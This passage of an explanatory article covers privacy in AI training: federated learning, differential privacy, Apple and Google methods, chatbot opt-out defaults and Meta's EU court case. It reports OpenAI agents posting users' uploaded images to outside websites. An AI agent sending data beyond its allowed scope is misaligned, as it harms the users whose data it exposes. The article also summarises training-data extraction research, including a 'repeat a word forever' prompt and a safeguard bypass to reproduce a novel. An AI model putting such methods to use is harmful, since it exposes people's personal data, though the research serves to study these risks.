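A year later, Xu and colleagues reported more than twenty models with ρ between 0.2 and 2. In live tests in five European countries, users picked the new models' suggestions 3% to 8% more often than those of the older, simpler models. Differential privacy had little effect on accuracy for this task. Compared with neural networks trained without it, results ranged from a 0.4% loss for US English to a 0.2% gain for Indian English. Google had first trained the private models on public web text, which saved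 about a thousand rounds of training on users' phones.

A strong privacy guarantee required many users. Portugal, with about 0.8 million available phones, got a weaker guarantee (ρ = 1.86) than Brazil, with 16.6 million (ρ = 0.45). With more phones, Google can wait longer before using the same one again. Xu and Zhang later reached ε = 0.994 for Brazil by using more than 12,000 phones a round and letting each take part at most twice. A rival keyboard with a tenth of the users would have to accept a worse model or promise its users less privacy.

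### Synthetic messages

Google can also produce training text without any users. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, asked large language models trained on public data to pick out web text on topics people might discuss by phone, turn articles into chats, and invent conversations such as messages to family. They then trained Gboard's small models on the results before the private training on phones. After this first stage, the models' next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained on ordinary web text. After the private training, the advantage was slight. Adapting small models to users' typing improved important measures in the live product by 3% to 13%, and Xu and Zhang still call this step critical.

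For proofreading, Gboard uses a larger model that would be hard to train on phones. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a large model to insert common mistakes into synthetic messages, producing pairs of wrong and corrected sentences. They then gave more weight to the sentences they estimated were closest to real typing, based on live tests and scores from a small model trained privately on phones. The scores bring some information about users' habits into the larger model's training without including their messages.

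Engineers cannot read what people type on their phones and remove bad examples before training, as they can with synthetic messages, so if thousands of people misspell a word the same way, the model may learn the misspelling. Google relies on live tests to catch such problems, for example by measuring how often people change a word after typing it.

### Encrypted text on Google's servers

Google's newest system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), drops the original rule that text stays on the phone. Phones encrypt the training text and upload it to Google's servers, which process it in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to use the data. A key service, also in sealed hardware, releases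 the decryption key only to those programs, and the key expires after a set time. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the noisy result.

This lets training draw on more of the available phones. For a Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, and most of the rest never received a task. The new one collected text from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. Because the server has all the text before training starts, it can also space out each phone's contributions as widely as possible. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone contributed at most three times instead of eight, so the system needed much less noise to provide the same privacy.

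In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best English model had a privacy loss (ρ) of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Typing speed and the share of words people changed stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

The new system also lets outside experts check for the first time whether Google adds the noise, since the programs that handle the data are public. They still have to trust the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security weaknesses. Google's help page told Gboard users that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google", which describes the old system. Google can fairly say that its staff cannot read the uploads, but that is different from saying the text is not sent. Google had prepared for the change in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024),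 which redefined federated learning by its privacy principles instead of by where the training happens.

### Apple's noisy votes

In 2025, Apple described a way to improve features such as email summaries without collecting emails. It starts with a large set of synthetic emails on many topics, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Meta uses to find near-identical chats. Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have opted in to Device Analytics, a setting for sharing usage information. Each phone computes embeddings for a few recent emails, finds the closest synthetic email, and sends back a vote for it, which may be false.

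Suppose 10,000 phones choose among ten synthetic emails. Half vote truthfully and half vote at random, so each email gets about 500 random votes. If the tennis email is the closest match on 3,000 phones, it also gets about 1,500 truthful votes, for a total of about 2,000. Apple can subtract the 500 random votes and double the remaining 1,500 to recover the 3,000, but it cannot tell whether any particular vote for tennis was genuine. If only five phones contain emails about beekeeping, their two or three truthful votes are too few to detect among the random ones. In this example ε would be about 2.4, because a phone is eleven times as likely to vote for tennis if tennis is its true answer as it is otherwise.

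Apple then trains or tests its models on the most popular synthetic emails, or writes variations on them, perhaps about football, for another round of voting. It uses a similar poll to find popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emoji, and says hundreds of people must use a term before it can show up in the results.

Device Analytics is opt-in, but consent to it is rather general. Someone may have switched it on to help Apple fix crashes without expecting the phone to compare their emails with synthetic ones. The European rule that consent must be specific seems to require asking separately about this use. Nobody asks the people who sent those emails for consent.

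### Apple asks for the real thing

In June 2026 Apple still said that it did not use customers' private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the general models behind its AI features. That changed on 14 September with the release of iOS 27. People who switch on the new version of Siri now see a setup screen where they can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now", according to press reports collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026). Apple already collected such data from people who agreed to help improve Siri, but it now trains the foundation models on it too.

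Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that users who agree let Apple store and review what they say to Siri and their conversation history in the Siri app. Apple files the data under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. This hides the account but not the words, which often include names and addresses. For the older Siri and dictation setting, *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* allows Apple to keep data for up to two years, and a small reviewed portion for longer. Reviewers may also see relevant contact names.

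AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) concluded that Apple needed customer data after all to make Siri work well. Apple still collects noisy trends from people who share Device Analytics, so the new setting adds to the old method.

| Method | What leaves the phone | Who is asked | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, original system | A clipped update to the model | Nobody in advance, but users can opt out | At most 0.4% fewer suggestions picked in the tests against non-private models |
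| Gboard, 2026 system | Encrypted text | Nobody in advance, but users can opt out | No clear change from the earlier private model |
| Apple's email polling | A vote that may be false | People who opt in to Device Analytics | No published figure |
| Siri training since September 2026 | Audio and text that Apple can review | People who choose "Share Audio and Text" | None from noise |

Apple's polling reveals the least per phone, but Apple also learns the least from it. The polling shows which topics are common, while a Gboard update carries detailed information about how people put sentences together.

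### Why chats are harder

The largest model that Daly and colleagues have trained in their new system has 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smaller of the two models that Apple runs on phones has 3 billion. At four bytes per parameter, a full update to that model would take up 12 gigabytes, compared with 26 megabytes for the largest Gboard model of 2023. Noise is also more of a problem in larger models, because the server adds it to every parameter while the clipping limit holds the whole update to a fixed size. Pre-training on public text helps, and Google has trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy, as reported in Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling*. But Google trained it on its own servers, not on customers' phones.

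Many chatbots run on the company's servers, so the phone has to send the user's words there to get an answer. To protect the data, the company has to rely on noise, encryption and limits on who can see it.

Chats are also harder to learn from without reading them. Gboard can check its suggestion against the next word the user types, but nothing in the pancake conversation proves that spelt contains gluten. Meta pays people to read and judge such conversations, which is what these methods are meant to prevent.

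The correction about spelt is valuable partly because few users would know to make it. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a handful of people, including both secrets and useful facts. That limit does little harm on a keyboard, where the model mostly needs common phrases, but chatbot developers often want to learn from unusual failures.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a partial solution, in which Google uses sealed hardware to study how people use AI features on phones. Slides at USENIX (2026) show a language model sorting transcripts into categories and the system releasing only noisy counts, at ε = 1. In the example, it can report a common label such as "business meeting" but withholds a rare one, "alien encounter". A developer could learn in this way that many people ask about gluten, but would still have to find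 out elsewhere which recipes are safe.

### Whether a guarantee can replace consent

Under a strong guarantee, a model trained with Ana's sister's phone is almost the same as one trained without it. A stranger could learn things about her from the model almost as easily if she had refused, so asking her permission would protect her from very little. The noise also protects people who never read privacy notices, and bystanders such as Ana. Her sister cannot consent on her behalf, but the noise still hides a message about Ana's illness. This protection weakens when several people type the same thing. If five relatives write about Ana's illness, the limit on what the model can reveal about it rises from ε to 5ε.

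Requiring users' opt-in consent could weaken privacy for those who agree. If a tenth of Brazil's 16.6 million phones took part, the pool would be about twice the size of Portugal's, and Google would have to use the same phones more often or stop training earlier.

Someone may refuse for reasons other than exposure, because they object to doing unpaid work for Google or think that private letters should not be used to build a product. The formula does not address either objection. It shows that one person's typing makes almost no difference to the model, but Google uses typing from millions of people because together it makes a considerable difference. The company can't cite the small value of each contribution as a reason not to ask permission while relying on their large combined value.

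Google also chose how strong the guarantee should be. In early 2024 its models had ε values from 0.994 to 13.69, so people in different countries got very different protection without having any say in it. Google's own researchers do not treat the mathematics as a substitute for consent. McMahan and Thakurta list "transparency and consent" and anonymisation as separate principles, and Daly and colleagues include appropriate user control in their definition of federated learning. In Europe a company would also need a legal ground for any processing of personal data that happens before the noise is added, even if the finished model reveals nothing.

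The guarantee is a better argument for making refusal easy, because if one person's data barely changes the model, Google loses almost nothing when that person opts out. An opt-out system seems defensible with a low ε that outsiders can verify and a notice that people see. It is much harder to defend when ε is close to 10 and the switch is somewhere in the settings. Apple's new Siri screen asks a clear question, but a customer who taps "Share Audio and Text" gets no published mathematical limit on what the model may retain of their words.

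## Chat assistants that train on conversations by default

Apple asks Siri customers to choose between two buttons, but most major chatbot companies keep conversations as readable text on their servers and train on them unless the user finds a setting and turns it off (Barrett, 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*). Until 2025, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot, trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then switched to training on them unless they opted out.

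### Anthropic's pop-up

The announcement, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), appeared on 28 August and covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, on those accounts. New users would choose during sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after 8 October they could not continue using Claude until they chose. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log of past revisions, gives 28 September as the original deadline.

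Anthropic presented this as "giving users the choice". Hayden Field (2025) reported in The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that the pop-up had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a switch for training that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch therefore agreed to training. That is why Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic still writes in its log that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to".

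The change also raised the limit on how long Anthropic keeps conversations from 30 days to five years for people who allow training, so a chat from October 2025 could go into a model that Anthropic starts training in 2030. The limit stayed at 30 days for people who refuse. The new terms apply to new and resumed chats, so a user who reopened an old conversation about an illness to ask one more question brought it under the new terms.

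The new terms did not apply to Anthropic's business customers, who use Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, the interface other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

Anthropic said that users' data would help it detect scams and abuse, flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake, and make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. These reasons are plausible. For example, a filter that wrongly flags people writing crime fiction needs examples of their conversations to correct the error. But an opt-in switch would have brought in the same kinds of conversation from fewer people, so Anthropic presumably set the switch to on by default because it wanted more conversations.

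Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* called the switch "a quiet change". That seems unfair, because Anthropic announced it publicly, emailed its users and eventually showed them a window they had to respond to before continuing. Users who refused also lost no features. The objection to the preset choice is harder to answer, because a pre-ticked box does not count as consent in Europe. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's policy relies on a legitimate interest in making sure that AI benefits society.

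### What six companies' policies allowed

King and colleagues were about to publish their study of 28 policy documents when Anthropic announced its change, and they revised the study to account for it. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. By some estimates, the six companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the US market.

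For each company, the team began with the main privacy policy and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They then opened an account and collected the documents a new user would see. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mostly from California's privacy act, and a second team member checked each person's work. They chose not to use a language model for this because it might invent things.

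The table gives the main results as King and colleagues recorded them. "Not specified" means that the documents did not address the practice or were ambiguous about it.

| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
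| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The study's table and text do not always agree. The text includes Amazon among the companies that train by default, based on a notice in its chat window. It also groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to opt out, though the table lists one for Google, and it gives 13 as Amazon's minimum user age. Some of these discrepancies reflect how vague the documents are, but they still make a single cell in the table weak evidence about a company. The overall pattern of training by default is well supported.

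The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The policies date from May 2025, except Anthropic's, and several changed during the study. The sample is small and entirely American. Most importantly, King and colleagues read what companies say they may do and could not check which conversations were actually used to train a model.

The companies' policies on children differed widely. Anthropic did not allow users under 18, though it did not check ages when people opened accounts. Microsoft allowed teenagers but said it did not train on their data if they were logged in. Google would train on the data of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not address the point, and King and colleagues inferred that they probably treated teenagers like adults and trained on their chats by default. Even if that inference is wrong for any of the three, the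 legal difficulty remains, because children cannot legally consent, and a default that counts silence as agreement requires even less of them than a consent form would.

The sharpest contrast was between consumers and businesses. Companies typically excluded enterprise customers' data from training unless the customer opted in, which King and colleagues call a two-tiered system. Payment alone does not explain the difference, because Anthropic's paying Pro and Max subscribers have the same terms as free users. Businesses have lawyers and confidential information, and they can take a large contract elsewhere. Companies can evidently run a chatbot without training on its users' conversations, since they do so for the customers who would insist on it.

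King and colleagues also looked for promises to remove personal details before training. Only Microsoft named the kinds of detail it removes, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and it said it blurs faces in images. Removing these details protects people less in a conversation than in a form, because they give a chatbot more context. Someone who mentions having HIV may also say how they caught it, and with enough context like this a reader can recognise them without their name.

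### The terms in late 2026

The companies have since revised their terms but still train on conversations by default. ChatGPT users can opt out with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" or a request on OpenAI's privacy portal. They can also keep a conversation out of training by using Temporary Chat. Parents can now manage the setting for a linked teenager's account, according to OpenAI help text quoted on the forum Hacker News.

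Anthropic's latest revision, from July 2026, adds details about connected apps and checks on age and identity. It keeps the 2025 arrangement.

Google trains on chats with Gemini, its chatbot, by default. In July 2026 it said that it would also train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out, Axios reported. In 2025 it kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but it kept those that human reviewers had read for three years.

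Meta claims the broadest use of conversations. It says it can use chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and advertising across its services, although it excludes sensitive topics such as health, politics and religion from advertising. It has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" whose contents its servers do not store. When the Stanford team read Meta's policies, it found no clear way for users to refuse training.

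Under its 2025 terms, Microsoft trained its AI on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its advertisements, but not on the contents of uploaded files.

### What a refusal leaves out

Turning off the training setting excludes less than its label suggests. The easiest exception to trigger is the rating button. OpenAI warns on its help page that it may train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If Ana's sister had switched training off and then pressed thumbs-down on the spelt recipe, OpenAI could still have trained on the whole conversation, including the details of Ana's illness.

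Some people on Hacker News defended this on the grounds that a rating means nothing without the text it refers to. A model does learn from ratings only in connection with the answers rated, but that would justify using only the rated answer and perhaps the question before it, whereas a conversation may run for weeks and cover several subjects. The need for context also does not excuse leaving users to find out from a help page. OpenAI's policy page of March 2026 explained how to opt out but did not mention ratings.

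Business customers again get a different default. In OpenAI's testing area for API customers, users can't send feedback on a model's answers until the account owner enables it. A feedback form pictured in OpenAI's instructions for these customers includes a note that the company may train on the chat.

Anthropic makes a similar exception for feedback, which it keeps for five years. Wheeler adds that the company may still process conversations flagged for safety review after a user has refused training. This exception is easier to defend, since otherwise someone planning a fraud could keep the evidence from the company by changing a setting. But harmless conversations can also set off the filter, and those users may never learn that it happened.

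Opting out also applies only to future chats. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) points out that earlier eligible chats remain eligible for training, so someone who opts out after two years does not protect the chats from those two years.

People also read training data. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes reviewers paid by OpenAI to read users' chats. IBTimes UK reports that the project is called Project Lily and that reviewers could see memory summaries, ChatGPT's notes about a user, which provide context even after usernames are removed. Google's policy warns people not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest, but following it would mean avoiding subjects that many people use chatbots to discuss, such as health and relationships.

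Later that month a second risk of leaving training on came to light, one that few users would think of. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances in which an agent posted an image that a ChatGPT user had uploaded. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI got hosting companies to remove most of the images, but not yet all. All of the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The default setting had let their images into the systems where the agents worked, so opting out would have protected these users, even though no model ever repeated their images.

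### The setting that came back on

Some users say that ChatGPT's training setting does not stay off. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, summarises complaints from a Hacker News thread of 9 and 10 September 2026. The person who started the thread had turned training off, noted the date and later found it on again. Another had turned it off the week before. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, said that their setting had stayed off for months or years.

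An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy, but did not explain the reports. In a separate argument that week, the developer Edoardo Contente complained that having both an in-app switch and a portal request made it look as though neither was enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that the two are independent ways to opt out and that either is sufficient, which matches OpenAI's documentation.

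The complaints about the switch remain unproven. They rest on people's memories, and some users may have opted out on one account and checked another. However, several people independently described the same thing, and an ordinary software fault could cause the setting to be lost when an app updates or a subscription lapses, without any bad intent. Such a fault would also explain why so many others saw no problem. Users cannot settle this themselves because they can see only the switch's current position. OpenAI could settle it with little effort by giving users a dated log of changes to the setting or emailing them whenever it changes.

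### Do people know, and do they choose?

The default setting matters because most people never change it. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people in an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about further surveys. About 48% signed up when they had to tick a box to say yes, and about 96% did when they had to tick a box to say no. If chatbot users behaved the same way, around half of the people whose chats a company collects under an opt-out system would not have agreed under an opt-in one.

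Chats are more private than an email address, so the true share might be quite different. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found that defaults had a considerable effect on average, but the effect varied greatly and some studies found none. The design of the choice probably matters. Anthropic's pop-up at least showed the switch to every existing user, whereas a longtime ChatGPT user may never have opened the settings page that contains its switch.

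In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert surveyed 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in 2024, about a third of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. Most were unaware that companies could train on their data and that they could opt out. People who do not know about the training cannot have accepted it by leaving the default setting unchanged. Awareness may have risen since 2024, after the publicity over Anthropic's change and the leaked images.

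Users who find the switch see text that encourages them to leave it on. OpenAI labels it "Improve the model for everyone" and says below the label that sharing makes ChatGPT better "for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues consider this a form of guilt-tripping, because a user who refuses seems to be letting other people down. The statement is probably true, and a company may give its reasons. But the label doesn't mention that people may read the chats, which a user would want to know when deciding.

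ChatGPT users who turned off training in the app used to lose their chat history too, and opting out while keeping it required a separate request through the privacy portal. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents* reports that OpenAI later separated the two and put the current switch in the settings, which is why there are still two ways to opt out. Li (2025), in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy*, criticises OpenAI for tying privacy to reduced functionality and for making the more flexible control hard to find. By the European standard, consent on those terms was not freely given.

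Opting in does not guarantee understanding either. In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box, unticked by default, marked "Make this chat discoverable". A line below it explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. People ticked it for conversations that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison calls extremely private, and these turned up in search results until OpenAI withdrew the feature. Some of these users may have thought "discoverable" meant discoverable by the friend they were sending the link to, though the wording seems clear to anyone who knows how search engines index pages.

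Published refusal rates would help show how meaningful the choice is, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one in its terms. A low rate alone would be hard to interpret, because both contented users and unaware users leave the setting unchanged. Anthropic could compare the rate among people who had to answer the pop-up with the rate among those who chose during sign-up, and OpenAI could put the question to a random sample of users without preselecting an answer. If refusals jumped, that would mean many users had been included because of the default and not because they had agreed.

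One argument for the default rests on fairness rather than consent. ChatGPT users benefit from what earlier users contributed, so it may be fair to expect them to contribute in return. Some people on Hacker News made this point about mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's use of chats. The companies weaken the argument by exempting business customers, who use models trained on consumers' chats but by default don't contribute their own.

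### What withdrawal can undo

Users who change their minds about training can limit the use of their conversations in future models but can do very little about existing ones. Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations for future training. At OpenAI, opting out alone leaves earlier conversations eligible, so the strongest step a user can take is to opt out and also delete old conversations. Even then, a company may be unable to find the copy it should delete if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity, and the policies that King and colleagues read did not explain when companies do this.

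A trained model can sometimes reproduce a conversation from its training data almost word for word, although it does not store the conversation as a file and in most cases nobody can recover the text from its weights.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including people's contact details. They recognised the passages by matching them against a large collection of web pages, so the method could not have identified a private chat even if one had appeared.

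Models can still reproduce text from their training data despite later safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of it after they bypassed its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only about 4%.

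A famous novel is the easiest text for a model to reproduce, because the web holds many copies and quotations of it. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. That is roughly the cube of the number of copies. If the relationship held for small numbers, a paragraph pasted into three chats would come out 27 times as often as one pasted into a single chat. Meta's practice of dropping near-identical texts would also reduce this danger.

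The risk to users also depends on how a company trains on their chats. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, distinguishes three methods in remarks quoted in the Hacker News discussion. If a company trains a model to predict the words the user typed, the risk of the model repeating them is high, and Schulman calls this improper. If it puts the user's question to a large model and trains a smaller one to imitate the answer, the risk is low because the user's words serve only as a prompt. If it turns the conversation into a practice task for reinforcement learning, the risk of repetition is also low, but the model may still pick up the user's ideas. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "train" for all three methods, so users cannot tell which risk they are accepting.

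A dispute from September 2026 concerns the last possibility. The month before, OpenAI had announced ten mathematical results, including one on non-sofic groups, a subject in algebra. Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden who works on these groups, had discussed them with ChatGPT before the announcement, as had some of his colleagues. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained on those chats. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report from The Verge, he received an answer about direct access to his chats but not about training. heise online's *Streit um KI-Beweise* (2026) describes him as the latest mathematician to raise such a complaint.

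Thom's evidence is that OpenAI's work showed detailed knowledge of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to the result. This is suggestive, but OpenAI acknowledged that the result drew heavily on earlier work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun, and a model could have learned the methods from that. OpenAI had said earlier that its researchers and agents had not seen other mathematicians' unpublished work, but that it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from the use of its products had helped improve its models.

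Thom replied that removing a name does not remove the idea. According to the account on Hacker News, he had left training on until 29 June 2026, so opting out did not cover his earlier conversations. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether any of those conversations were used in training, and even with them it might be impossible to tell what one chat contributed.

Engineers can try to make a model forget particular material without retraining it from scratch, which is called unlearning, but the results are fragile. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove knowledge while keeping the model useful. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That rose to 83% after the team compressed the models by storing each number less precisely, a routine way to make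 models cheaper to run. The methods had apparently hidden much of the knowledge rather than removed it.

Retraining a model without the withdrawn data works, but no company will rebuild a large model each time a user asks. A company could leave the data out of its next model, which is what deletion offers in practice. King and colleagues mention that the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, has built language models that let data owners decide when the part trained on their data is active. This approach suits an organisation with a large collection of documents better than a person with a few hundred chats.

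### People in other people's chats

Some chats contain information about friends, patients and colleagues who don't know the chats exist. For example, a man might ask how to support a friend after her miscarriage, or a manager might paste in a colleague's sick note and ask for help with a reply. The man and the manager can switch training off, which also protects the friend and the colleague, who cannot do it themselves.

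The difference between consumer and business defaults is most arbitrary for people whose information is shared by someone else. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's letter. On the hospital's enterprise account, the letter is excluded from training by default. On the doctor's personal account, it can be used for training unless the doctor has opted out. The patient will not know which account the doctor used.

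Anthropic has at least published a notice for such people. The December 2024 notice, on model training, explained the rights of people who do not use Claude but whose data the company may process incidentally. Anthropic renamed it the Non-User Privacy Policy when it changed its defaults in 2025. Those rights are hard to use. The manager's colleague would first have to learn that the chat exists and guess which company holds it, and that company may already have removed the name she would search for.

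A language model can reveal things about people without having memorised anything about them. King and colleagues cite research showing that models can infer personal details from text they have not seen before, including details about people who never use a chatbot. Deleting a chat does not prevent these inferences. For bystanders, the useful safeguards are those a company applies before training without waiting for a request, such as removing names and health details from every conversation. King and colleagues recommend that companies do this by default.

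## Meta's use of European users' data without asking them first

Chatbot companies train on what people type to their chatbots. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also wanted to train on what its European users had posted for other people to see, some of it years before chatbots became popular. Instead of asking for their consent, it relied on legitimate interest and gave users a form to object. In May 2025 a German court had less than two weeks to decide whether to stop the training.

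### From the first plan to the Cologne court

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on data from adult users in the EU. The DPC supervises how Meta handles personal data across the EU because Meta's European headquarters is in Ireland. In June Meta told users that training would start on the 26th. The privacy campaign group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries. The DPC and a German consumer association also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the plan.

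The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the board adopted in December. Meta revised its plan. The DPC collected comments from other regulators and asked for further changes. Meta's safeguards included a right to object and software that strips identifying details from the training data. The DPC did not forbid the training, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

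On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. The plan covered everything adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, including profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews, and photos and videos on public Instagram accounts. It also covered people's conversations with Meta AI, the company's chatbot.

noyb sent Meta a formal warning and threatened a class action, but the consumer association went to court first. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had also opened urgent proceedings and wanted to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three months, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before the start date.

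The judgment, which the association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, covers only public posts because the association limited its application to them. The judges therefore did not examine conversations with Meta AI, which are often more private than public comments. The association even suggested that Meta could train on those conversations alone, as a less intrusive alternative.

### The legitimate interest test

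The EU's Court of Justice uses a three-step test for legitimate interest. The company must pursue a lawful interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Because the case was urgent, the Cologne judges could make only a provisional assessment, and Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than not.

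A commercial interest can be legitimate, but it must be real, not speculative, and the company must state it precisely. Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant that answers questions in chats, helps to plan holidays and drafts texts, adapted to regional customs. It was about to start training, so the judges accepted the interest as concrete. Fuchs, who spoke at the hearing, agreed that it was. noyb objects that in 2023 the Court of Justice rejected legitimate interest as a ground for Meta's personalised advertising, and asks why AI training should be treated more generously. The Court did not rule out advertising as a legitimate interest but found that users' rights outweighed it, so the comparison matters more for the balancing than for this step.

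Necessity was harder to show. Processing is necessary only if no equally suitable method intrudes less on people's privacy. The association proposed anonymous or synthetic data and argued that Meta would have to justify every item it used. The judges replied that nobody could do that, and that the European board would hardly have accepted legitimate interest as a possible ground for AI training if the conditions were impossible to meet. They saw no reliable alternative that would teach a model regional customs, and said scraping the web would intrude more because none of Meta's safeguards would apply.

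Critics can fairly say that the judges accepted "regional" data as necessary without asking how much of it Meta needed. A model can learn German idioms from only some people's posts. The court found it more likely than not that Meta depended on this data, but it compared using the posts with using none of them, and did not consider using only those of people who had agreed.

In the balancing, the judges considered how the training affects people and whether people could have expected it. The posts were already visible to anyone, even through search engines, so the judges thought training on them would rarely cause new social or professional harm. They also wrote that a model is not an archive, although it may reproduce some personal data and data is hard to delete from it afterwards.

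The judges ruled against Meta on what users could expect, holding that people could expect their posts to be used for AI training only from 26 June 2024, the date in Meta's first announcement. Fuchs preferred 27 May 2025. He also pointed out that improving an existing service is quite different from building a new model that anyone can use. Someone who joined Facebook in 2010 could have posted for 14 years without any reason to expect this use.

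The court allowed Meta to use the older posts anyway because users could keep them out by making them private or sending in the objection form. The judges considered about six weeks' notice long enough. They also gave weight to the EU's stated aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. For posts from before the summer of 2024, the ruling therefore depends heavily on whether the form works.

### People and facts the form does not cover

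An objection covers only the account of the person who makes it. If Ana's sister posts a public photo of a birthday cake and writes that it is gluten-free because Ana has coeliac disease, Ana's own objection does not cover that post. Her sister would have to object or make the post private. Schools, kindergartens, companies and fan pages cannot object for their accounts, so if a kindergarten posts pictures of its summer party, a parent can only ask it to take them down or hide them.

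The judges acknowledged this gap, including for children, whose photos adults post. They allowed the training mainly because they thought the risk to each person was small. A fact that appears once in an enormous dataset will probably not come out of the model in recognisable form. This agrees with the finding that models reproduce repeated passages far more often than unique ones. The argument is less reassuring for someone whose illness or arrest many people posted about.

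Ana's disease raises a further problem. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole dataset, even if only one item is sensitive. Nobody disputed that Meta's dataset would contain sensitive items.

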